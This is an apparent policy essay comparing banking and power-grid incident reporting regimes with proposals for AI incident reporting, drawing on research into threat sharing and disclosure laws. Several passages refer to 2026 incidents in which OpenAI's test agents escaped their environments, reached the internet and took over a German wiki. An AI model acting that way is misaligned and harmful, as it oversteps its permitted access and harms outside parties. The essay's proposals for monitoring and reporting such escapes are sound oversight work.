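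FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). In 2025 it began holding calls within hours of an incident's announcement so that members could hear from the people directly involved and get advice. The review also describes a firm that read two FS-ISAC reports on North Koreans who pose as remote IT workers, then discovered that one such person had applied for 12 of its engineering and developer jobs. AI developers also hire engineers remotely, and a warning like this would take its sender almost no effort.

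FS-ISAC chose these stories to attract members, and the review does not count the warnings that nobody needed or that arrived too late. According to the review, the new chief executive asked more than 200 members and partners for their views, and their main concern was the growing risk from critical technology suppliers, a group that increasingly includes AI companies.

The best-known test of the system began in September 2012, when attackers flooded the websites of the largest US banks with traffic so that customers could not log in. The attacks came in waves into 2013, and US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them. FS-ISAC raised its alert level in the first days, and its members compared the attack traffic and the measures that had blocked it. The attackers hit different banks on different days, so a bank attacked on Tuesday could help one attacked on Wednesday.

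The banks helped each other without being legally required to, but conditions were about as favourable to sharing as possible. The attackers were outsiders, and customers could already see that the websites were down, so the banks had little to hide. A bank could also explain how it had filtered the traffic without revealing its loans or prices. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents got out of their tests in May and June 2026, the company's own systems were at fault and nobody outside could see it. The banks' cooperation is therefore good evidence that rivals will help each other against a common enemy, but weak evidence that they will admit their own mistakes.

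### What the law makes banks report

Voluntary sharing in finance also developed under supervision. Long before banks had a fixed deadline for reporting cyber incidents, federal examiners could inspect a bank's security and order changes. A bank that hid a weakness from its peers still had to worry about an examiner finding it. This makes it hard to say how much of FS-ISAC's success comes from trust.

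The fixed deadline came in 2022, when a rule from the three main federal banking regulators began requiring a bank to tell its regulator about a serious computer incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has happened. An incident counts if it has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to do so. The bank can report it by phone or email, and there is no set form. A company that provides services to banks must also tell its bank customers if an incident disrupts those services for four hours or more. The rule does not require a bank to warn other banks. Sharing threat intelligence stayed voluntary, more than 20 years after FS-ISAC began operating.

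The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, makes the same distinction. It requires financial companies to report major technology incidents to their national authority, but lets them choose whether to exchange threat intelligence with each other or tell the authority about a significant threat that has not yet harmed them.

DORA requires three reports. A company sends a brief first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one, with the root cause, within a month after that. The 24-hour limit prevents a company from postponing its first notice indefinitely by classifying the incident slowly. The 36-hour deadline for American banks starts only once the bank has determined that an incident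 must be reported.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the first year's figures. It counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 for each company covered. The actual number was higher, because the authorities left out the roughly 15 percent of incidents for which they had not received a final report by 5 February 2026. But one event can produce many reports. When the euro area's main payment system failed for about ten hours in February 2025, every company that suffered a major incident as a result had to report it separately.

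Cyberattacks and other security incidents made up only 10 percent of the total, or about 340 reports. A third of those involved floods of traffic, the method used against American banks in 2012. Half of all major incidents came from systems that failed or malfunctioned, 29 percent from failures at suppliers and other third parties, and 12 percent from human error. Companies could give more than one cause.

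These figures give some support to compulsion. Hundreds of the reports describe mistakes by a company's own staff, which companies are least likely to volunteer. But most of the incidents had to be reported because a service was down for too long or because they affected too many clients or transactions. Customers notice when they can't pay for their shopping, so a bank could hardly have kept such an incident secret. DORA shows that companies will report visible failures when the law requires it, but not that they would report an invisible one, such as an AI agent that got onto the internet and came back.

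How long a duty has existed may also matter. Banks reported 0.57 incidents each and payment companies 0.23, and both have had to report major incidents under an earlier EU law since 2018. The published totals imply a rate of roughly 0.06 per company in the remaining sectors, about a ninth of the banks' rate. Some of this gap has other causes, since banks run more services that people use every day, and many small banks share a supplier whose failure leads to dozens of reports. Still, a new AI reporting law would probably produce few reports at first, and officials shouldn't conclude that little had gone wrong.

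The early reports might also be poor. Almost 40 percent of DORA reports gave the cost of a major incident as zero, although companies are supposed to count the staff time they spend on it. Another 15 percent left the cost blank. Some companies entered a date in the field for money recovered. One company misapplied the criteria for so long that it raised the total for its whole sector. Banks make these mistakes despite years of practice and large compliance departments, so AI developers will need a simple form and someone at the receiving end who phones them with questions.

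### The wall inside the grid's sharing centre

In the electricity sector, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. It also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which dates from 1999. Utilities that share information with the E-ISAC are therefore giving it to an organisation that can penalise them, although NERC describes the centre as organisationally isolated from its enforcement work.

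Two rules in NERC's *E-ISAC Code of Conduct* separate E-ISAC staff from enforcement staff. E-ISAC staff may not pass on information about possible violations that they come across in their work, and enforcement staff may not try to get such information from them. Both rules cover indirect as well as direct contact, so an informal hint would break them.

Suppose a utility tells the E-ISAC that an intruder got in through the account of a contractor who left months ago. Other utilities can then check for old accounts of their own. Leaving the account open may have violated a security standard, but the E-ISAC's analyst can't tell the enforcement staff about it, and they can't ask. NERC can still penalise the utility if an auditor finds the account in the utility's own records at the next inspection. This separation removes the extra risk of reporting but leaves the utility responsible for its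 original failure. Rep. Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would treat developers' reports in much the same way.

NERC's board adopted the policy behind these rules in March 2013, more than six years after the federal government had certified NERC to develop and enforce grid standards. So an enforcement body can add a wall later. But utilities have to trust NERC to police its own staff, and the board can change the policy. A wall that Congress wrote into law would be harder to remove.

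The E-ISAC asks utilities to report far more than the law requires. Its guide (E-ISAC, 2026) lists drones near power facilities, attempted break-ins, vandalism, gunfire and threats against staff. Many of these incidents do no damage to the grid, but several in one region might be the work of the same people.

### Sensors and secret intelligence

Some utilities also share through the voluntary Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which the E-ISAC manages with the Energy Department. Each installs a device at the edge of its network to copy information about incoming and outgoing traffic. Analysts at one of the department's national laboratories compare this information with data from other utilities and with classified intelligence about foreign groups.

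If an address that a foreign group uses appears in a utility's traffic, the analysts can tell the utility which machine to examine without revealing how they know about the address. They can also send unclassified warnings to the rest of the sector. This gives the utility some of the benefit of secret intelligence even if nobody on its staff has a security clearance. The Energy Department says the participating utilities serve more than 75 percent of electricity customers in the continental United States. Reaching that share doesn't require many participants, because a few dozen large utilities serve most customers and thousands of small ones serve the rest.

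CRISP's sensors send their data without anyone at the utility first deciding that something is worth reporting. This is an advantage over voluntary and compulsory reports, which both depend on staff to recognise an incident. An automatic feed from OpenAI would have given outsiders a chance to disagree with the on-call staff's decision to let testing continue after June's alert.

A copy of CRISP for AI developers would still have missed the escapes, because its analysts look for known foreign groups and OpenAI's agents did not belong to one. A useful sensor would have to detect any connection from a test environment to an outside address. Since tests involve no customers, it would also avoid most of the privacy problems of collecting people's chatbot conversations.

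### The reporting rule that produced no reports

Utilities also have a compulsory reporting rule, a NERC standard called CIP-008. The older version gave a utility one hour to notify the E-ISAC of an incident. But the hour began only when the utility determined that the incident had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", meaning the core jobs that keep the grid running. Utilities reported no incidents in 2015 and 2016.

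The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, believed that incidents had occurred despite the count of zero for 2016. FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), usually called Order 848, compared that count with two other federal records. The Energy Department's form for grid disturbances showed four cyber incidents that year, two suspected attacks and two actual ones. A response team at the Department of Homeland Security had handled 59 incidents in the energy sector.

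The larger number includes oil and gas companies, which CIP-008 does not cover, and the team doesn't publish a separate figure for electricity. So the old trigger could have missed anywhere from a handful to several dozen incidents. NERC agreed that the trigger was too narrow. It had already recommended counting near misses, or "zero-consequence incidents that might be precursors to something more serious".

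FERC ordered NERC to add attempted compromises to its reporting standard. Under the new version, utilities must report incidents that compromise, or attempt to compromise, the electronic boundary around important grid systems or the equipment that controls and monitors access to them. Each report must describe the effect on operations, how the attacker got in or tried to, and how far the intrusion went. Reports still go to the E-ISAC, with a copy to the Department of Homeland Security. FERC receives only an anonymous annual summary, not the individual reports.

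Utilities and their trade associations had objected that a duty to report would weaken voluntary sharing, because security staff would spend their time on compliance. FERC disagreed, pointing out that utilities already had to log failed logins, so reporting some of them would add little work. It also said that nobody had explained convincingly why compulsory reports would displace voluntary ones.

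EnergySec, a nonprofit that works on energy companies' security, raised a more practical objection. It supported reporting successful attacks on the boundary and the access equipment. But most failed logins are harmless, and EnergySec warned that deciding which ones count as attempted attacks is "highly subjective". FERC left NERC's drafters to find the right threshold. The new version took effect in January 2021.

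| Year | What utilities had to report | Compulsory reports | What they described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Compromise or disruption of a reliability task | 0 | |
| 2016 | The same | 0 | |
| 2021 | Attempts as well | 2 | Two failed attempts |
| 2022 | The same | 8 | Two break-ins to supporting systems, among others |
| 2023 | The same | 3 | Three incidents involving outside contractors |
| 2024 | The same | 3 | Three reports of failed attempts |
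| 2025 | The same | 1 | |

NERC's *Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) and *2022 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2023) give the counts for 2021 and 2022. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) reports one incident in 2025, the fewest since the new version took effect. The broader trigger produced 17 reports in five years from the whole North American grid. According to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025), none of the 16 incidents reported by the end of 2024 met the standard's stricter definition of a "reportable" incident, which still excludes attempts. If FERC had not added attempts, the E-ISAC would probably have continued to receive no reports.

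By the third quarter of 2021, the new version had not materially changed the number of reports, so NERC started a review. It questioned about 30 utilities and published the results in its *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022). Most of the utilities had advanced detection tools and trained staff, so they did not lack information. But EnergySec had been right about the definition, because the standard let each utility choose its own criteria for what counted as an attempt, and most left some discretion to their staff.

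The rule's limited scope is another reason for the low numbers. *A collective effort to share malicious cyber activity benefits all*, from MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, explains that the standard covers only the most critical systems and the equipment that protects them. Attackers mostly go for easier targets, such as office computers connected to the internet. A utility could suffer a serious break-in to its business network without having to report it under CIP-008.

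It's also possible that serious attempts on these systems are rare, since utilities protect them best. But NERC didn't find its low numbers reassuring, and had said that the absence of reportable incidents in 2016 did not mean the risk was low. The European Supervisory Authorities, by contrast, took their own low number of cyber incidents as a sign that companies' safeguards seem to be working. NERC's caution seems wiser, because a low count can result from good security, a narrow definition, undetected intruders or staff who decided not to report, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

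The few reports that arrived show why attempts are worth collecting. In 2024, a utility reported failed logins from two addresses, apparently in Wyoming and Florida, that had both tried the same username. It concluded that one attacker was behind both. The stolen login in the first section followed almost the same pattern, but each company in that example had 500 failed or odd logins a day, or about 180,000 a year. An AI reporting rule has to pick out the few that matter. CIP-008 leaves that choice to each company, and few reports arrive as a result.

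The industry's fear that compulsory reporting would reduce voluntary sharing remains untested. NERC's annual reports count only compulsory reports, so they can't show whether utilities began to voluntarily share less with the E-ISAC. Utilities across the whole grid filed only three or four compulsory reports a year, so writing them can't have distracted many people, although utilities also had to build procedures for deciding what to report.

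Fixing the definition has been slow. NERC's staff recommended a minimum threshold for attempts in June 2022, and NERC appointed a drafting team in July 2023. In March 2025, more than seven years after FERC proposed the change in December 2017, the team was still drafting and the standard still did not define an attempt.

Part of the delay stems from FERC's choice in Order 848. NERC had wanted to collect the reports through a standing request for data, which it could have changed more easily. FERC chose an enforceable standard because it could approve the wording and audit compliance. That made sense for a stable industry, but the types of AI incident change much faster than the types of attack on a power station. An AI law could make the duty to report permanent and let an agency revise the list of reportable events every few months.

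### How far AI resembles a bank or a power company

The most obvious difference between finance and AI is the number of companies. An anonymous report to FS-ISAC could have come from any of 5,000 firms. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so each reader of an anonymous report knows it came from one of five others, and a detail about the model would usually reveal which one. Anonymity therefore protects AI developers much less than it protects banks, so legal protection matters more to them.

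The small number of reports would also make statistics useless. If six developers each had incidents at the same rate as European banks, an authority would receive three or four reports a year. NERC's *2023 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2024) says that 13 reports in three years were too few to establish trends in how attackers worked. Officials who receive AI incident reports should treat each one as a possible warning and act on it straight away, rather than wait to collect enough for an annual summary.

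Rivalry also differs between the sectors. Most American utilities don't compete for the same households, so a utility loses little by helping its neighbour, and a failure at one can spread to the other through the grid. The electricity sector is therefore a poor guide to how AI developers will behave. Banks compete but still share information, mostly about criminals. AI developers should also find this kind of information easiest to share, for example when somebody is trying to steal model weights from all of them.

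Those thieves may work for governments, as the bank attackers allegedly did. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI developers face state threats that no single company can handle, and they include sharing classified intelligence with developers among the field's priorities. CRISP shows that this can work without giving every engineer a clearance. Developers have more to lose than banks do, because a stolen copy of a model can't be cancelled like a stolen card number. This makes a quick warning more valuable to other developers. It also makes the full report more dangerous to store, because a description of how thieves reached the weights could help other thieves.

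NERC dealt with that problem in its first annual report by publishing the number of incidents and putting the descriptions in a confidential appendix, which it asked to have protected for five years. AI developers could divide their reports the same way, but there are so few of them that even the number of incidents would reveal a lot.

### Supervisors and self-inflicted incidents

AI has no equivalent of a bank examiner or of NERC. Officials who receive a bank's report can compare it with what they already know about the bank, and can visit if the report doesn't make sense. If an AI reporting law only set up a way to receive reports, officials would have only what the developer chose to write. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would fill part of this gap, but bank regulators took decades to build up a staff of experienced examiners.

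Trust between companies would take time as well. FS-ISAC and the E-ISAC are both more than 25 years old, and IT-ISAC says people considered ISACs ineffective until fairly recently. A new AI-ISAC is better compared with FS-ISAC in its first few years, when its members hadn't yet been through an emergency together. Supporters of voluntary sharing sometimes argue as though it would start with the reputation FS-ISAC has today.

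Because AI has no old regulator, Congress could keep incident reporting separate from enforcement from the beginning. NERC had to add that separation to an organisation that already enforced rules, and it barred the people who took reports from passing signs of a violation to the people who punished it. The White House has so far done the opposite. Its Super Intelligence Force demands reports of incidents, its head has called it the "cop on the beat", and one of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the developers. A developer that reports an incident to the force may therefore also be reporting it to the people who could punish the developer. The 12-month limit on liability that the administration has asked agencies to adopt would help, but unlike a separation of reporting from enforcement, it would expire.

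In most of the AI incidents of 2026, the company's own model caused the harm. The record of voluntary sharing is least useful for these cases, because FS-ISAC's best-known success came against outside attackers. The closest parallel to a model that misbehaves in a test is a system failure at a bank, which DORA's compulsory reporting rules cover. The experience of the two sectors therefore suggests keeping the exchange of information about attackers voluntary and making companies legally responsible for reporting their own failures. That duty would have to cover failures that customers can't see, and neither DORA's figures nor CIP-008's record shows a law doing this well.

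Utilities could disagree about what counted as an attempted attack under CIP-008, which at least shows the problem with basing such a duty on a judgment call. The practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026 have the same problem, because they define a "control near-miss" partly by whether it creates a reasonably foreseeable risk, and two honest engineers could disagree about that. A duty to report whenever an agent in a closed test connects to an outside machine would depend on a fact that everyone could agree on. It would have covered OpenAI's agents in May 2026 without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous they were. It would also catch some harmless connections, so developers would need a quick way to report those.

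Finance has also gone further than the AI laws on suppliers. DORA allows a technology supplier, under certain conditions, to send one combined report for all the financial companies affected by its failure. If several AI developers used the same faulty test environment from a contractor such as Irregular, a single report from the contractor could list them all and show officials a common cause that separate reports might hide.

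Europe's system for passing reports across borders is the hardest part to copy. About a third of the major incidents reported under DORA affected more than one country, and around 8 percent affected more than ten. National authorities send the details to the European supervisors and the European Central Bank, which can alert authorities in other member states. This works because all of them apply the same law. AI developers also have customers, and now victims, in many countries, but an American reporting law would inform American officials. If such a law had been in force when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, officials in Washington might have learned of it without the wiki's owner or anyone in Germany being told.

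## Whether reporting duties produce information that defenders use

The number of reports a regulator receives doesn't show whether anyone used them to stop an attack. Researchers have mostly studied this question indirectly. Some have compared threat feeds, the lists of hostile addresses and files that companies buy or exchange, to see how much one defender could learn from another. Others have examined identity theft or share prices after companies disclosed breaches or were caught hiding them.

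### How little each supplier sees

Threat feeds from different suppliers overlap little, so pooling them could add information that any single feed lacks. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious files over nearly eight months. They sorted the addresses by type of threat and counted how many appeared in only one feed. The share was 73 percent for scanners, which probe networks for weaknesses, 88 percent for machines that guess passwords, and over 97 percent for each of the other four types. The file feeds also hardly overlapped, and address data from 2016 showed the same pattern.

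This could mean that each supplier sees a different part of what attackers do, or that the feeds contain many errors. Li and colleagues tested the scanner feeds against a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to contact those addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them in a few minutes is almost certainly scanning. The telescope picked up 85 percent of the addresses in the feeds, which suggests that the feeds were mostly accurate. But all the feeds together contained less than 2 percent of the 20.7 million scanning addresses that the telescope recorded in three months.

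A few of the lists also mistakenly included addresses that belonged to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, so a company that automatically blocked everything on them would have cut off its own staff from those services.

The telescope detects only indiscriminate scanning, which is the least worrying threat in the study. It can't detect someone who sends one careful email to one engineer. For the other threats, Li and colleagues had no complete list of real attacks to compare the feeds with.

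Most of these feeds were free or cheap. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compares the feeds of two leading vendors, in a market where high-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The team had rare access to this data because one researcher worked as an intern at a customer. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, yet on average only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the indicators for a group appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, the slower vendor was on average more than a month behind, though that figure is based on only 44 cases.

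By a rough calculation, each vendor may have seen only a small part of the pool of hostile activity. Over five months of 2018, Vendor 2 listed 13 percent of Vendor 1's indicators, while Vendor 1 listed 1.3 percent of Vendor 2's. If both had drawn at random from the same pool, Vendor 2 would have seen about 13 percent of it and Vendor 1 about 1.3 percent, and a customer who paid for both would have seen about 14 percent (1 − 0.87 × 0.987). But vendors don't draw at random. They have different customers in different countries, so each could cover its own area fairly well and still overlap little with the other. The true coverage may therefore be higher.

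Defenders who pool information receive mostly information they did not already have. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) tested whether pooling helps victims of attacks predict further attacks. It generally did, but the gain depended heavily on the choice of partner and was sometimes small. Sharing helped most between victims that already had the most attackers in common, and sharing information only about those attackers worked almost as well as sharing everything.

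That is encouraging for AI developers, because a few companies facing the same attackers could get most of the benefit without sharing all their logs. Correct predictions are closer to what defenders want than a count of list entries, although predicting an attack is not the same as blocking it.

A group with a narrow subject may also find things that general systems miss. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) studied a community that shared threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already identified 58.4 percent of the web domains on the community's whole blocklist, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19. This supports having a specialist group for AI incidents, although the evidence comes from one community in an unusual emergency. The figures also don't show that listing the new domains protected anyone.

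### What security teams do with it

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, whose employers pay for threat intelligence. Hardly any tried to measure how much a supplier missed, and they cared far more about their analysts' time. One head of security operations said that a paid source had negative value because its false alarms took so long to check. A bank analyst tended to ignore a trusted group that emailed constantly, but was likely to read another that wrote twice a year.

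All 14 valued an explanation of what an event was and why it mattered to them. A team leader at an oil and gas company often heard about threats earlier from other companies in the sector than from paid suppliers, as supporters of voluntary sharing would predict. But these are the habits of well-funded teams, and a small AI company may have no analysts.

Much of the threat intelligence shared publicly doesn't meet these needs. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million items from ten public sources, published between 2014 and 2023 in STIX, a standard format for threat data. The format can describe an attacker's aims and methods in detail, but over 90 percent of the items were malware signatures or web addresses. Only 0.09 percent of the indicators came with a rule that a security system could use to detect the attack automatically. Of the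 entries that named an attacker, 19 percent contained incorrect information.

Some types of information were shared faster than others. About 72 percent of web addresses appeared in these public sources no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files and links. Malware signatures arrived much more slowly, which matters because 54 percent of malware samples are active for only a day, according to research that Jin and colleagues cite. Closed groups may share better information than these public sources.

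A security team at another company couldn't write a detection rule from California's short form, even if the state sent it the same afternoon. The fuller reports under the EU's code of practice would include the context the interviewees wanted, but the final version may come two months after the incident is over.

### The government's automated exchange

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the longest-running test of protected voluntary sharing with the US government. The Internet Governance Project treats its decline since 2020 as evidence against government clearinghouses, but the yearly figures in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) complicate that argument.

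| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Half the participants left AIS in 2021, but the volume of shared indicators fell by only 18 percent. In 2022 just 15 more left, but the volume fell by 92 percent because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The Record, reporting on the inspector general's 2024 audit, says the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS. Neither the audit nor CISA named the agency.

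The auditors also criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. According to FedScoop, the 2015 act required the Department of Homeland Security to promote sharing, so CISA had failed to do something Congress asked for.

Neither explanation involves fear of lawsuits. The system lost more than half its participants even though the act's legal protections were in force throughout. Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, but it wasn't enough here.

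The recovery in 2024 is just as fragile. One private platform joined that March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, so it accounts for over 8 million of the year's 10.3 million. Many of those are probably the same indicators counted twice. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $11 an indicator in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024, but this drop does not show that the system became ten times better value.

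Volume was a poor guide to quality even when participation was growing. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA made only limited progress in improving the quality of shared information in 2019 and 2020, while the number of participants grew by more than a tenth.

For the 2025 report, the inspectors asked 135 current and former participants what they thought of AIS. Ten private organisations replied, and the participants the inspectors interviewed called the system useful and effective. People who use a service are more likely to answer questions about it, so these responses are nearly worthless as a measure of opinion. The survey does show how little anyone knows about what happens to an indicator after the government sends it out.

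### What disclosure laws have changed

The best evidence that a disclosure law can reduce harm concerns identity theft. In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Because the states acted in different years, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states that had a law with states that had not yet passed one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

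If the estimate is right, the benefit is modest but real. Complaints are an imperfect measure, since many victims never complain and those who do often can't tell how the thief got their details. A breach letter might also prompt complaints from people who otherwise wouldn't have made them, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

The study also can't separate two ways the laws might work. People notified of a breach can cancel a card or watch their accounts, and companies that want to avoid sending notices may spend more on security. Only the second effect would carry over to a developer that loses its model weights.

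Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed to investors with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell in the month of discovery by about 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks and about 3.6 percent for withheld ones. They concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks.

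This evidence supports compulsory reporting fairly well, because it suggests that the missing reports are the important ones. But investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, in which case the withheld attacks were less severe than the price falls imply. The data also omit attacks that never became public.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tightened its disclosure rules in July 2023. Since that December, a listed company has had to report a cyber incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would endanger national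 security or public safety.

Such a filing is written for investors, and defenders at other organisations get little from it. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed under the SEC's rule that a state-backed group had read some of its employees' email. The company filed a week after detecting the intruders and said that the incident had not materially affected its operations. Six days later, Microsoft's security staff published something more useful to defenders, guidance on how the group worked and how other organisations could look for it. The rule didn't require that guidance. It may have encouraged Microsoft to publish it, since the incident was already public, but Microsoft had often published such guidance before the rule existed.

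Criminals have also used the rule against their victims. In November 2023, a ransomware group complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose its attack. The deadline wasn't yet in force, but the group evidently saw it as a way to pressure victims. Banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the requirement in May 2025, partly because criminals could exploit it in this way. In 2026, Trout and colleagues still recommended it as the model for severe AI incidents.

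The rule would need changes to suit AI, because it doesn't bind privately held developers and it measures an incident's importance by the effect on investors. If an agent escaped a test environment and broke into a small company's server, the incident might cost a large developer almost nothing, and the developer could honestly call it immaterial.

Surveys by security vendors are weak evidence of how often companies conceal breaches, though they seem to measure it more directly. A vendor might announce that 53 percent of respondents admitted withholding breach reports. The vendor usually sells something that the result makes more attractive, and the respondents are whoever agreed to answer. It may be unclear from the question whether they withheld the report from a regulator, a customer or their own boss. Even if the answers are accurate, the figure is a share of respondents, not of breaches.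 If 100 respondents each had twenty reports to make, and 53 of them withheld one each while the rest withheld none, fewer than 3 percent of the reports would have been withheld.

### Investigations that nobody writes down

A company can report only what it has found out, and American companies have a reason to investigate less thoroughly, or at least to write less down. When customers sue over a breach, their lawyers ask for the investigators' report. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant on the bank's 2019 breach, rejecting the bank's argument that the report was confidential because its lawyers had commissioned it.

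*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. It finds that lawyers often run the investigation to keep its results out of court. They tell investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict who at the company may see the findings, and frequently ask for no written report at all. The people who have to fix the network may therefore never read an account of how the attacker got in, and insurers can't learn which safeguards failed.

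Interviews can show that a practice exists and why, but not how many later breaches it causes. The practice is still a serious problem for reporting laws. If a law demands a root-cause analysis, a company whose investigators gave their conclusions over the phone has no document to draw on, and its lawyers will write the official version with the next lawsuit in mind. The structured forensic report that Trout and colleagues want insurers to require before paying a major claim would meet the same resistance.

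Rep. Moran's bill would keep a developer's report out of court, but plaintiffs could still ask for the investigation behind it. A law meant to encourage honest investigations would probably have to protect them too, while leaving the underlying facts available to plaintiffs.

AI developers have one advantage here because testing an agent produces a transcript before lawyers get involved, so nobody can avoid creating that record. But a nervous company could keep transcripts for 30 days instead of a year. Under that policy, Anthropic would have had no record of most of the incidents it found in 2026, some of which were months old when staff first read about them.

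If companies must report only the breaches they know about, they may also have a reason not to look for them. The economic models predict this, and it makes sense, but there is little direct evidence. None of the studies here checks whether companies cut their monitoring or kept logs for less time after a reporting law took effect. The closest evidence is the behaviour that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe, which comes more from fear of lawsuits than from reporting duties.

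Too many reports can also be a problem. Some of the first companies to file under the SEC's rule reported incidents that they had not found to be material, presumably because filing too much seemed safer than filing too little. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that handles company filings, asked companies to put such reports under a different heading so that investors could pick out the serious ones.

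How much this matters depends on the number of companies covered. CISA's forecast for CIRCIA comes to roughly 50 reports a day. If each took half an hour to read, four analysts could handle them all, but working out which reports described the same attacker would take many more analysts. A law for a handful of frontier developers would produce far fewer reports, so lawmakers can set a broad trigger for AI incidents without overwhelming the analysts. The bank analyst's habits suggest that the government should then limit what it sends out, because recipients would soon stop reading a weekly bulletin with one useful item.

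### How to measure attacks prevented

None of this research counts attacks that defenders stopped because of a report. Romanosky and colleagues came closest by measuring harm to consumers. The feed studies measured lists, and Amir and colleagues measured share prices. Official reviews are even further from such a count. The 2015 act required inspectors general to report every two years on matters such as whether agencies followed their procedures, classified indicators properly and acted on what they received. Mondaq reports that one of these joint reviews judged the sharing "adequate", which describes the process rather than its results.

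It is hard but possible to measure what would have happened without a warning. In 2014, after researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They warned the operators of a randomly chosen group first and the rest later. *The Matter of Heartbleed* reports that the warning raised the rate of fixing by nearly 50 percent. Because the first group was chosen at random, the warning almost certainly caused the difference.

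A large sharing group could do something similar with attacks. When it learned of a new attacker, it would warn half its members immediately and the others a day later, then ask both halves to search their logs for successful break-ins during that day. Deliberately delaying an urgent warning would be hard to defend, but if staff have to phone members one at a time, some members have to wait anyway, and calling them in random order adds no delay.

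If the attacker breaks into 2 percent of unwarned companies during the day and a warning halves that rate, a standard calculation shows that the study would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. FS-ISAC, with more than 5,000 member firms, has just enough to do this with a single warning, but few attackers break into 2 percent of an industry in a day. A smaller group would have to combine the results of many warnings.

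Six frontier developers are far too few for such an experiment. Instead, they could record when each company received each warning, whether it searched, what it found, and whether the activity was still going on. The first entry would be OpenAI's disclosure in July, which led to discoveries when Anthropic searched but came too late to stop those attacks.

An auditor could test whether a reporting duty brings incidents to light by planting some. With the agreement of a developer's senior management, but without telling the monitoring staff, the auditor would make test agents contact an outside machine that the auditor controls. If the company reported six of 20 planted incidents, its estimated reporting rate would be 30 percent, and 12 reports of real incidents in a year would suggest that about 40 had occurred. With only 20 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent,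 so the real total might be as low as 22 or as high as 100. Even that range would improve on what is known now, provided the planted incidents were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

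## Who should be told what, and when

A reporting law that everyone supports in principle can still fail if its deadline is so long that warnings become useless, or if companies are afraid to report to the recipient it names. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that people often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, although these are distinct tools with different purposes. A warning to other companies has to be quick and may turn out to be wrong, while a report to an authority takes longer because it has to be accurate. If a law requires a single form with a single deadline for both purposes, companies will probably file it too late to warn others and with too little detail for anyone to learn from it.

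The forum's members would have to obey such a law, so they have an interest in keeping the compulsory part small. But separating the warning from the report also makes compromise easier, because each camp objects to only some of the pieces.

### What should trigger a report

Lawmakers can require a report after actual harm, a failed security control, behaviour that surprised the developer, or a near miss. The table applies each trigger to the events of late May 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet, where they should not have been.

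| Trigger | What staff must establish first | Would it cover May 2026? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Somebody was hurt or lost money | No | The warning comes after the damage |
| Security failure | A control did not hold | Yes | It misses odd behaviour that breaks no control |
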